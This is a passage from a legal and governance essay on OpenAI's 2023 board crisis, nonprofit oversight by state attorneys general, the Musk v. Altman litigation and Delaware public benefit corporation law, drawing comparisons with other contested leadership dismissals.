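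By Tuesday night they had a deal under which Altman returned as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. In limited concessions to the old directors, Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024.

### Investors and the share sale

The dismissal also interrupted a sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A group led by Thrive Capital was due to complete the deal the following month, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The sale was on again after Altman returned, and could reach $1 billion or more, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If only employees had sold shares, $1 billion would have averaged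 $1.3 million each.

The sale gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back, but Microsoft's offer mattered at least as much, because it let them threaten to resign with little risk. Someone who resigns over a principle normally risks losing a salary and unsold shares. OpenAI's employees could expect new jobs with the same colleagues and boss, and Microsoft estimated that they would lose little money.

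Nadella's offer was defensive. He told the court the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to Microsoft's competitors, and that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He wanted OpenAI to continue under Altman, and the offer helped make that happen without Microsoft having to pay the $25 billion.

### A dispute over safety or a loss of trust?

At the time, many outsiders assumed the directors had removed Altman for moving too fast with dangerous technology. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, still say that the safety mission was apparently part of the reason. Some of the evidence fits this view. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. Murati also texted Altman during the crisis that the directors simply didn't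 want his "hand on agi".

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate Sam Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

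There are reasons to treat the review with caution. Altman had proposed the new board and had told Microsoft that Taylor would handle the investigation, which Taylor and Summers then ran. OpenAI published only a summary, and Zilis, who is close to Musk, testified that the public never learned what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Some of the findings, however, favoured the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement had described their reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, as the Daily Journal reported. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

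The later testimony mostly supports the review. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Shear had said on taking the job that the board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Microsoft's executives had a less flattering version of the same explanation. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email from that weekend in which Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Nadella suspected "jealousies".

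Trust and safety are hard to separate at an AI developer. A part-time director cannot inspect a model and has to rely on what the chief executive reports about it. If the reports are unreliable, the director cannot tell whether the organisation is being careful. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point as an expert witness for Musk's side, which paid him $1,500 an hour. He said that if Altman did skip a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo and mislead colleagues about it, the board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

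The directors' distrust explains why they dismissed the chief executive without any single scandal, but not why the dismissal was reversed. Boards often dismiss chief executives they no longer trust, and most of those dismissals stand.

### Poor preparation

WilmerHale found that the directors rushed the dismissal without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected it to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

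This largely explains the letter. On Friday afternoon staff learned that a popular chief executive was gone, for reasons nobody would describe. Three days later they were on their third chief executive. Employees who might have sympathised with the board had no evidence to defend it with. Murati knew most of the evidence and could have vouched for the decision, but she kept quiet about having helped bring it about. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

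Nadella, too, told the court that the directors never gave him a clear reason for firing Altman. He called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In an interview on the Monday of the crisis, he said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted OpenAI's governance to change, as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*.

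Some of the secrecy was reasonable. The directors needed all four of their votes, so they could not risk Altman learning of the plan and winning one of them over. They also had reason not to tell Nadella, who was on good terms with Altman and might have warned him. But they could still have prepared a detailed explanation to release on Friday, hired outside lawyers to interview the people named in Sutskever's memo, and made sure that their interim chief executive supported them. They could also have suspended Altman during an investigation, which would have let them reverse course without losing their seats.

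But the board might have failed even with better preparation. A full account of Altman's alleged lies would have invited a lawsuit and a public argument over each item, and the GPT-4 Turbo claim might not have held up. Microsoft would still have had the same interest in keeping Altman.

### Power that existed only on paper

Another explanation is that no board in this position could have won. The directors had the right to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not make anyone work there. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He told the court that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft could have carried on if OpenAI had collapsed.

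Microsoft's offer to hire the staff also removed the best threat the directors could have made, which was to let OpenAI collapse rather than leave it under Altman. A collapse would otherwise have scattered the team and perhaps slowed the technology down. After the offer, it would have moved the same people, under the same leader, into an ordinary company with no charity controlling it. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to keep OpenAI intact and bargain over the new board.

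This theory explains the reversal better than the scale of the revolt. Microsoft's offer gave it leverage only because nearly all of OpenAI's staff seemed ready to accept it. If half the staff had stayed, the directors would have had a damaged but working organisation. The concessions the directors won are also hard to explain with this theory. Altman wanted to return with a friendlier board but had to accept D'Angelo, Summers and an investigation. Smith warned Altman that Summers was "so mercurial" and that the choice was too risky.

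### The University of Virginia in 2012

The University of Virginia went through a similar crisis without staff shares or an investor like Microsoft. It is a public university, so the state's governor appoints its board, but like a charity it has no owners. On June 8, 2012, the board's head, Helen Dragas, and her deputy told President Teresa Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her. Dragas had gathered support from members privately, and the full board of 16 had not met to discuss removing her. The university announced Sullivan's resignation two days later, citing a "philosophical difference of opinion".

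The faculty senate voted no confidence in the board within the week. Students, former students and donors protested, and Dragas's deputy resigned. The board appointed an interim president, who soon put his acceptance on hold. Governor Bob McDonnell then warned that he would ask every board member to resign if the board did not settle the matter at its next meeting. On June 26 the board unanimously reinstated Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

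As at OpenAI, the directors had prepared in secret, given a vague reason and failed to win over the people who would have to work under the new leader. The tenured professors who revolted had no share sale to protect, so such a revolt does not require a financial motive. The board had 16 members, so its failure was not due to a shortage of directors. The main difference was that the governor could threaten to remove the board. No official had that power over OpenAI's directors, so staff and Microsoft had to make refusing to resign worse for them than resigning.

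### Founders whom companies did remove

Uber's investors forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017. By then the company had spent months investigating complaints of harassment and other misconduct. It had dismissed more than 20 employees, and its board had adopted the recommendations of an outside inquiry led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. Five large investors, who together held about 40% of the votes, then demanded Kalanick's resignation, and he resigned within a day. More than 1,000 of Uber's more than 12,000 employees signed a petition for his return. The board hired a new chief executive that August.

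The clothing company American Apparel had a harder time removing its founder, Dov Charney. Its directors voted to remove him in June 2014 over alleged misconduct. Charney owned about 27% of the shares and raised this to roughly 43% with a hedge fund's help. A lender demanded early repayment of a $10 million loan because of the dismissal. Most of the directors left under a settlement that July, which made Charney's future at the company depend on an outside investigation. The new board dismissed him for good in December, after the investigation ended. The dismissal lasted, but the company filed for bankruptcy the following year.

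These cases suggest that OpenAI's directors lacked two things. Both companies had investigations that people outside the boardroom could take seriously. Both also had large investors with votes, and once those investors accepted the founder's removal, the founder had nobody powerful enough to appeal to. OpenAI's largest investor had no vote and wanted the chief executive back.

Company boards can fail in the same way, however. The board of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in June 2014. Thousands of employees protested, deliveries stopped and customers stayed away. By the end of August Demoulas had agreed to buy out the relatives who controlled the board and was back in charge. Shareholders with a clear majority of votes still couldn't run the shops without the staff.

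### Research on boards in both forms

No study seems to compare how often nonprofit and company boards reverse a dismissal. Investors regularly replace founders, at least in young companies. Noam Wasserman reported in 2008 that half the founders of 212 American start-ups he studied had stepped down as chief executive by the time their company was three years old, most of them under pressure.

Small boards can be effective. David Yermack's 1996 study of 452 large US industrial companies found that those with smaller boards had higher market values and that their chief executives faced a stronger threat of dismissal after poor results. A 2012 study of nonprofits by Rajesh Aggarwal, Mark Evans and Dhananjay Nanda found that larger boards were associated with better overall performance but a weaker link between managers' pay and results. Both studies are correlational, and neither is evidence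 that OpenAI's board failed simply because it had six members. Its more obvious weakness was that the majority for removing the chief executive depended on all four of its votes.

Directors' expertise also seems to matter. Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu found in 2015 that boards with more independent directors from the company's industry tied chief executives' jobs more closely to performance. OpenAI's outside directors knew technology and AI policy, but none was known for leading a large organisation through a contested dismissal.

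Nonprofit boards do remove leaders, and James Brickley and Lawrence Van Horn found in 2002 that chief executives of nonprofit hospitals were more likely to lose their jobs after poor financial results, much as they would in companies. Altman's results by that measure were extremely good. The directors of any nonprofit or company would have found it hard to dismiss the head of the world's fastest-growing consumer product over concerns about his honesty, and would have needed unusually clear evidence.

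### The form's failures and the board's

The directors made their own mistakes when they stayed silent after Friday, left the memo unchecked, appointed a reluctant interim chief executive and failed to foresee Microsoft's reaction. University trustees made several of the same mistakes, but nothing in nonprofit law encourages them, and a company's directors could make them just as easily. These mistakes are probably the main reason the revolt was so fast and nearly unanimous.

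The nonprofit form played a smaller part in the failure. OpenAI's board chose its own members, so no outside electors could insist that it fill its three empty seats or recruit people with the right experience. The directors had no financial interest in the outcome, but they also had no shareholders or other constituency to vouch for them in the crisis.

The board had so much to lose by holding out because OpenAI combined a charity with an investor-funded business. Its staff held valuable shares, and its main supplier, Microsoft, could take in the entire workforce. A charity that paid only salaries and owned its computers would have been less exposed, though it could still have lost, as the University of Virginia's board did. If the directors had published a well-supported case against Altman on November 17, they might have kept enough of the staff to appoint someone else, but they would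 still have had to persuade Microsoft to keep supplying the computers.

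## Who can hold a nonprofit board to its mission?

The staff and investors who defeated the board in November 2023 had no legal duty to protect OpenAI's mission and could not have sued the board for neglecting it. US law lets only a small group sue a charity's board for this, partly because judges fear that anyone with a grudge could otherwise burden a charity with lawsuits.

| Enforcer | Source of its power | What it can obtain |
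|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Represents the people the charity is meant to serve | Records, repayment, removal of directors, a court order blocking a deal |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Grants the federal tax exemption | An audit, penalties on insiders, loss of the exemption |
| Donor | Usually a condition attached to the gift | Proper use of that gift, or its return |
| Director | A seat on the board, in some states | A court order against the other directors |
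| Voting member | The charity's bylaws, if it has members | New directors, sometimes a lawsuit on the charity's behalf |
| Anyone else | None, in most cases | Publicity, or a complaint to the officials above |

### State attorneys general

A food bank's clients can complain to a reporter, but OpenAI's charity exists to benefit all of humanity, so no particular person can claim to be its client. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also answers to the attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters.

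Most attorneys general have few people to oversee charities. Cindy Lott, Elizabeth Boris and colleagues surveyed state charity regulators for a 2016 report and counted about 355 full-time posts nationwide. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time post. The US had more than a million charities, so each post covered at least 2,800 on average. Much of the work is registering charities and pursuing fraudulent fundraisers. Lawsuits over whether an honest board has drifted from its purpose are rare, though nobody seems to keep a national count.

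Attorneys general are politicians, and voters elect them in 43 states, including California and Delaware. An attorney general with a political motive can still uncover real misconduct. Letitia James called the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit that campaigns for gun rights, a "terrorist organization" while running for attorney general of New York in 2018. She sued to dissolve it two years later. A judge refused to allow that, but in 2024 a jury found that the association's longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent millions of dollars.

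### The tax authority

The IRS can penalise insiders who take too much from a charity. An executive who receives $1 million more than the job is worth has to return it and pay a 25% tax of $250,000. If the executive doesn't return the money in time, the IRS can charge another $2 million. The IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption, but this leaves the same board in charge of a poorer organisation. Neither penalty is much use against directors who neglect the mission but take nothing for themselves.

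IRS audits of charities are rare too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the IRS had examined 0.71% of charities the year before, down from 0.81% in 2011. At that rate, a charity would be examined about once every 140 years on average. Anyone can send the IRS a complaint, but tax secrecy laws prevent the agency from revealing what it did in response.

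State officials may leave tax questions to the IRS even when they are already reviewing the charity. California's attorney general did so with OpenAI in April 2025, according to a letter from OpenAI. There is no public sign that the IRS has challenged OpenAI's tax exemption.

### Donors, directors and members

Under the traditional rule, donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless they kept a right to get it back. In an interview with Fortune (2025), law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari compared donors to parents who cannot choose a grown child's career.

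A California case from 2005 shows where the rule becomes uncertain. A foundation had given the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) money for a professorship in heart and lung surgery. If UCLA did not meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The foundation accused UCLA of failing to appoint someone qualified, and an appeal court let it sue. Lawyers still disagree about whether the foundation's conditions were enough to let it sue or whether it also needed the clause that moved the money elsewhere. Many donors can sue if conditions are enough, but very few can if they also need such a clause.

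Directors know far more than donors about what a charity is doing, but they can lose the right to sue when they lose their seats. Debra Turner, a director of a California foundation, sued fellow directors over their conduct. While the case was pending, her term ended and the board did not re-elect her. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that she could no longer pursue the claims, though the attorney general could take them up. OpenAI's directors may lack even this limited right. In asking a court to reject Musk's claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that the California statute granting the right covers only charities incorporated in that state.

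Some nonprofits, such as the Sierra Club, have members who elect the board, but most large charities do not. Musk was formally a member of OpenAI until he left its board in February 2018, so he was no longer a member when it created its capped-profit subsidiary a year later.

A private person can also ask the California attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name as a relator. Musk and Shivon Zilis asked for permission, and the attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

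All these enforcers also depend on the wording of a charity's mission, which the board can sometimes change. OpenAI's founding certificate stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". That commitment is much harder to break, because selling access to a secret model arguably counts as distributing it.

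### OpenAI's plan to end its charity's control

By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Altman was discussing a new structure with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced on FindLaw. Private benefit is the tax-law term for using a charity to enrich private people. OpenAI was considering reducing that risk by taking the business away from the charity, rather than by keeping the charity in control and paying insiders less.

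Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news reports about OpenAI's planned restructuring. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In December, more than two months after the review began, OpenAI published a plan under which the charity would give up control of the business, receive shares in it and spend its money on causes such as health, education and science.

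The attorneys general had to consider whether a charity with this mission could give up control at all and, if it could, make sure it received a fair price.

### Musk's bid

In January 2025 Musk's lawyer asked the two attorneys general to make OpenAI hold an auction. The next month Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, including its control of OpenAI. These assets had no obvious market price. The charity held a capped stake in the business and a claim on any profits left after everyone had reached their caps, and nobody had ever sold control of a leading AI developer.

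Press reports had suggested that the charity might receive about a quarter of the new company. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October, so a quarter was worth about $39 billion. Musk's group was offering two and a half times as much:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| A quarter of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation ($157 billion) | $39 billion |
| A quarter at its March 2025 valuation ($300 billion) | $75 billion |
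| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion |
| The Foundation's 26% stake, October 2025 | about $130 billion |

If $39 billion was a fair price for the shares alone, Musk's group valued control at about $58 billion. Bidders for listed companies normally pay roughly 20% to 40% above the market price to gain control, while the premium here would be about 150%. It falls to 30% at the March valuation, so much of the gap may reflect how fast OpenAI's price was rising.

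Musk may not have wanted the bid to succeed. His lawyers said within days that he would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, and OpenAI told Bonta that it was a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor". OpenAI's board rejected the bid. A charity's directors do not have to sell to the highest bidder, and OpenAI's directors could reasonably have thought that Musk's ownership would harm the mission.

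However, even an insincere bid can be useful evidence. After February, an attorney general who let the charity give up control for $39 billion would have had to explain why a rival had offered so much more. That comparison mattered much less once OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. By October the Foundation's shares were worth more than Musk had offered, and it had kept the control he was trying to buy.

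### The retreat of May 2025

In April, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI*, 2025). Another group of critics, Not for Private Gain (2025), wrote to both attorneys general the same month. Its letter had more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025).

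The petition's main concern was that insiders controlled a huge amount of charitable wealth, a problem that a new charity with independent directors could solve. Not for Private Gain, by contrast, argued that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity and that building AGI "is not its mission". If so, a rich charity with no say over OpenAI's models could not carry out that mission, however well it spent its money on hospitals or schools.

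On May 5 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. Ten days later its lawyers replied that much of the petition attacked a plan OpenAI had dropped. They also defended the 2019 restructuring, saying the charity had transferred its assets to the new subsidiary at a fair price set by an independent valuation. They compared OpenAI with Mozilla, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

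The petitioners had also asked whether California could apply its own law to a Delaware charity. OpenAI's lawyers declined to discuss this while cooperating with both states. If Bonta had sued, he would probably have had to win that argument, so he had a reason to settle too.

The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but asked for details, because formal control could mean little under Delaware's default rules. The attorneys general kept negotiating through the summer. In September they also wrote to OpenAI about deaths that had followed users' long conversations with chatbots, and said that the company's safeguards had not worked.

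On October 28, 2025, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI. Neither official sued, and the terms left the charity in control. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" over the original proposal but still "inherently contrary" to the charity's mission.

### Musk v. Altman: the claims

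Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August. The new case grew to 26 claims, including racketeering and false advertising. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them because they did not state a valid legal claim. Musk gave up his contract claims in October 2025. He dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

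That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman: unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, and breach of charitable trust. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million for medical research, the hospital holds that money in trust and may not spend it on a car park. No such trust arises if the donor gives the money for the hospital's general purposes, at least under the legal guide that both sides cited. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI commit the alleged breach.

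OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had donated his roughly $38 million without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and did not object.

OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk had never donated the cash to OpenAI. He had given much of it to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts run by firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, then recommends which charity should receive it. The fund usually follows the recommendation but does not have to. OpenAI argued that the funds were the real donors and had set no conditions.

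In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments as reasons to avoid a trial. The funds had always followed Musk's recommendations, and she thought that ruling out such donors would leave fewer people to enforce the conditions on many gifts. She also disagreed that a condition must add something to what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, so a gift to an open-source nonprofit on condition that it remain one might too. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had set that condition.

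Gonzalez Rogers also read the UCLA case broadly, as allowing a donor to sue even if the donor kept no right to get the money back. Her ruling could encourage other donors to sue, but she is a federal trial judge, and California's courts need not follow her. The parties were still disputing Musk's right to sue during the trial. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes arguments over whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's gifts. Musk said such solicitation gave him a right to sue under California's fundraising law.

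Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI. Altman told Musk in September 2017 that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent a similar assurance. In notes that November, Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later "then it was a lie". But Musk himself had negotiated to control a for-profit version some months earlier.

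### Musk v. Altman: the time limit

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, starting when he discovered the breach or should have discovered it. He filed in August 2024, so the claim was too late if the three years started before August 2021. He had only two years to sue for unjust enrichment.

OpenAI could point to several earlier warnings. Altman sent Musk a summary of the terms for the capped-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

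Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the subsidiary's profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or told him that the charity had transferred "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. All of the charity's employees had also moved to the subsidiary.

Musk's lawyers said the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion on terms that they said removed the profit caps. The court record shows caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion on Microsoft's three main investments, far below the $1.3 trillion that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* had calculated. But the $60 billion cap was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases it would have reached about $370 billion, which partly supports the lawyers' claim.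 Even a cap that high would have limited Microsoft's profits if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed. She adopted the finding as the court's own, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. When the verdict arrived, she was hearing evidence about remedies from an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

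Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring in March 2025, she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Varona.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless called the verdict "a substantive one". The verdict does weaken Musk's claim that his co-founders withheld information from him, because the jury must have thought he knew enough to sue years earlier. But he could have waited too long to sue and still have been wronged.

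Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, to prevent "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A finding that one donor sued too late sets no precedent about what charities may do with their assets. No ruling on an appeal has been reported. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested Musk would find it difficult to win, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact. Appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. If this one did, the case would probably return to the trial court with the main questions still undecided.

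Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for donors when a charity changes in small steps. In 2019 OpenAI could have told a court that the charity still controlled everything and that investors' profits were capped. By the time those answers were less convincing, Musk had, in the jury's view, run out of time to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, which would allow a case until March 2029 if counted from March 2019. But Attorney General Bonta has already accepted the structure that replaced the 2019 one.

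### How much the attorneys general achieved

The attorneys general probably did more than anyone else to keep OpenAI's business under its charity. Musk failed to get a court order in March 2025 or permission to sue on the state's behalf in April. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the business from the charity's control. Jennings's office said she and Bonta had prompted the change. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. The petitions and Musk's lawsuit may have made the officials bolder, but only the officials could credibly threaten to block the deal on the public's behalf.

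The attorneys general were less outmatched than one might expect from the staffing figures. Delaware could hire a bank for one important case, and SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025 helped both states. Even if OpenAI eventually won a lawsuit, the case could have run past the deadline and cost the company $20 billion of investment, so the attorneys general did not need to be sure of winning.

The worry about politics has more support. Bonta announced that OpenAI had also promised to stay in California. That promise keeps the charity within reach of his office, but also keeps jobs and tax revenue in the state, which matter more to his voters than to the rest of humanity. In August 2025, during the review, Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. There is no evidence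 that the money influenced either official.

Business rivals can also try to use attorneys general against each other. Musk had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of OpenAI's assets. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the same two offices to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

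A more serious limitation is that the two offices had this much power only because OpenAI wanted to complete a large transaction. In 2019, the charity moved its staff and most of its technology into a company with private investors. OpenAI says it reported the change to California, but neither office publicly objected, and no investor's deadline depended on their approval. Jennings also obtained a promise of advance notice before significant changes to OpenAI's governance. That should help with another restructuring, but OpenAI would not have to give notice if the charity's directors simply stopped questioning the company's decisions.

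## Who can hold a company's board to account?

Shareholders hold the legal power over a company's board. They can vote directors out, sue them, sell their shares or accept a bidder's offer for the whole company, though these powers work best when the complaint is about money. No official supervises a company's purpose the way an attorney general supervises a charity's.

### Votes, sales and takeovers

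At most listed companies the board's candidates run unopposed, but a dissatisfied investor can nominate rivals. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the oil company's 12 board seats. The fund's managers cared about climate change, but they persuaded much larger funds to support them by arguing that Exxon's strategy would lose shareholders money.

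Investors can also sell their shares, which is easier but usually puts less pressure on the board. If many investors sell, the share price falls, which hurts executives and staff who own shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new ones. A company that covers its costs from its own income can tolerate a low share price for years.

A low share price can also attract a bidder who thinks a different board would make more money. The threat of a takeover restrains managers who waste money, but not a company that profits by taking risks with other people's safety, since its share price may be high. A bidder also needs enough votes, and Musk and Zuckerberg can each block any takeover of their companies.

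### Why courts leave most decisions to directors

When a shareholder sues over a bad decision, courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and for the company's benefit. The shareholder has to overcome that presumption with facts, such as evidence that a director stood to gain personally.

The business judgment rule protects some odd decisions. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team that played no night games at home. A shareholder sued, saying the team was losing money by refusing to install floodlights. Philip Wrigley, the team's president, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. In 1968 an Illinois appeal court dismissed the case because it saw no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest, and declined to judge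 whether floodlights would pay.

An AI developer's directors could defend safety spending as an investment in the company's long-term value. Weiss therefore thinks founders overstate the need for special legal forms. Start-ups can also ask investors to promise not to sue, and venture capitalists rarely sue founders because suing would damage their reputation with other founders.

Directors get into legal trouble when they deny that profit matters. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its controlling owners had justified the measure as a way to protect the site's public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. A board that openly wanted to give up most of the company's profits for humanity's sake would be safer in a public benefit corporation (PBC).

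Shareholders have had some success suing directors for ignoring danger altogether. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold contaminated products that killed three people. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a derivative suit against the company's directors go ahead because the board allegedly had no system for learning about food-safety problems. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million in 2021. The money went to the company, as in any derivative suit, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

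An AI developer's directors could face such a suit if they never arranged to see the results of safety tests. Their legal risk would be much lower if they saw the results and released the model anyway. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. That would make it harder for directors to plead ignorance, though whoever controls the board would presumably choose the committee.

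### Delaware's public benefit corporation law

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and the public benefit, but this duty is very hard to enforce. Under Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute, a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

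Suppose a developer's testers report that a new model could help people attack power grids. The directors read the report, discuss the danger, the public benefit and the sales they would lose by delaying, and release the model. A shareholder who sues them for recklessness will almost certainly lose, because the directors were informed and some sensible people would have agreed with them. If the board had delayed the release instead, a shareholder who sued over the delay would lose for the same reason. The shareholder's best chance would be to show that the directors never read the report.

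Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest. The statute also limits the damages a successful plaintiff could win. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A PBC director who has no conflict of interest and fails to balance the three interests is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A court could still order the board to change course, but the directors would probably not have to pay damages.

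Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum holding. In an unlisted PBC they must own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed one they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A listing therefore makes a suit much easier to bring:

| Company | Type of suit | Minimum holding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group, an unlisted Delaware PBC | To enforce the balance | 2%, or about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation |
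| Anthropic, a listed Delaware PBC | To enforce the balance | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the listing price |
| Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware company | Derivative suit | One share |
| SpaceX, an ordinary Texas company | Derivative suit | 3%, or about $53 billion at the expected listing price |

People outside the company cannot sue under this law, however badly its conduct affects them. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit or their own interests. They can still sue the company for an injury. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, did so in August 2025. People can bring such claims against any company, but usually only after the harm has happened.

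A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and standards and assesses the results itself. The company does not have to publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless its own rules require it.

### The first court ruling

Nobody appears to have won a suit to enforce the balancing duty since Delaware created the PBC in 2013. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed their shares or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, but courts have said very little about them. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court ruled against shareholders on July 29, 2026, in the first decision on PBC directors' duties.

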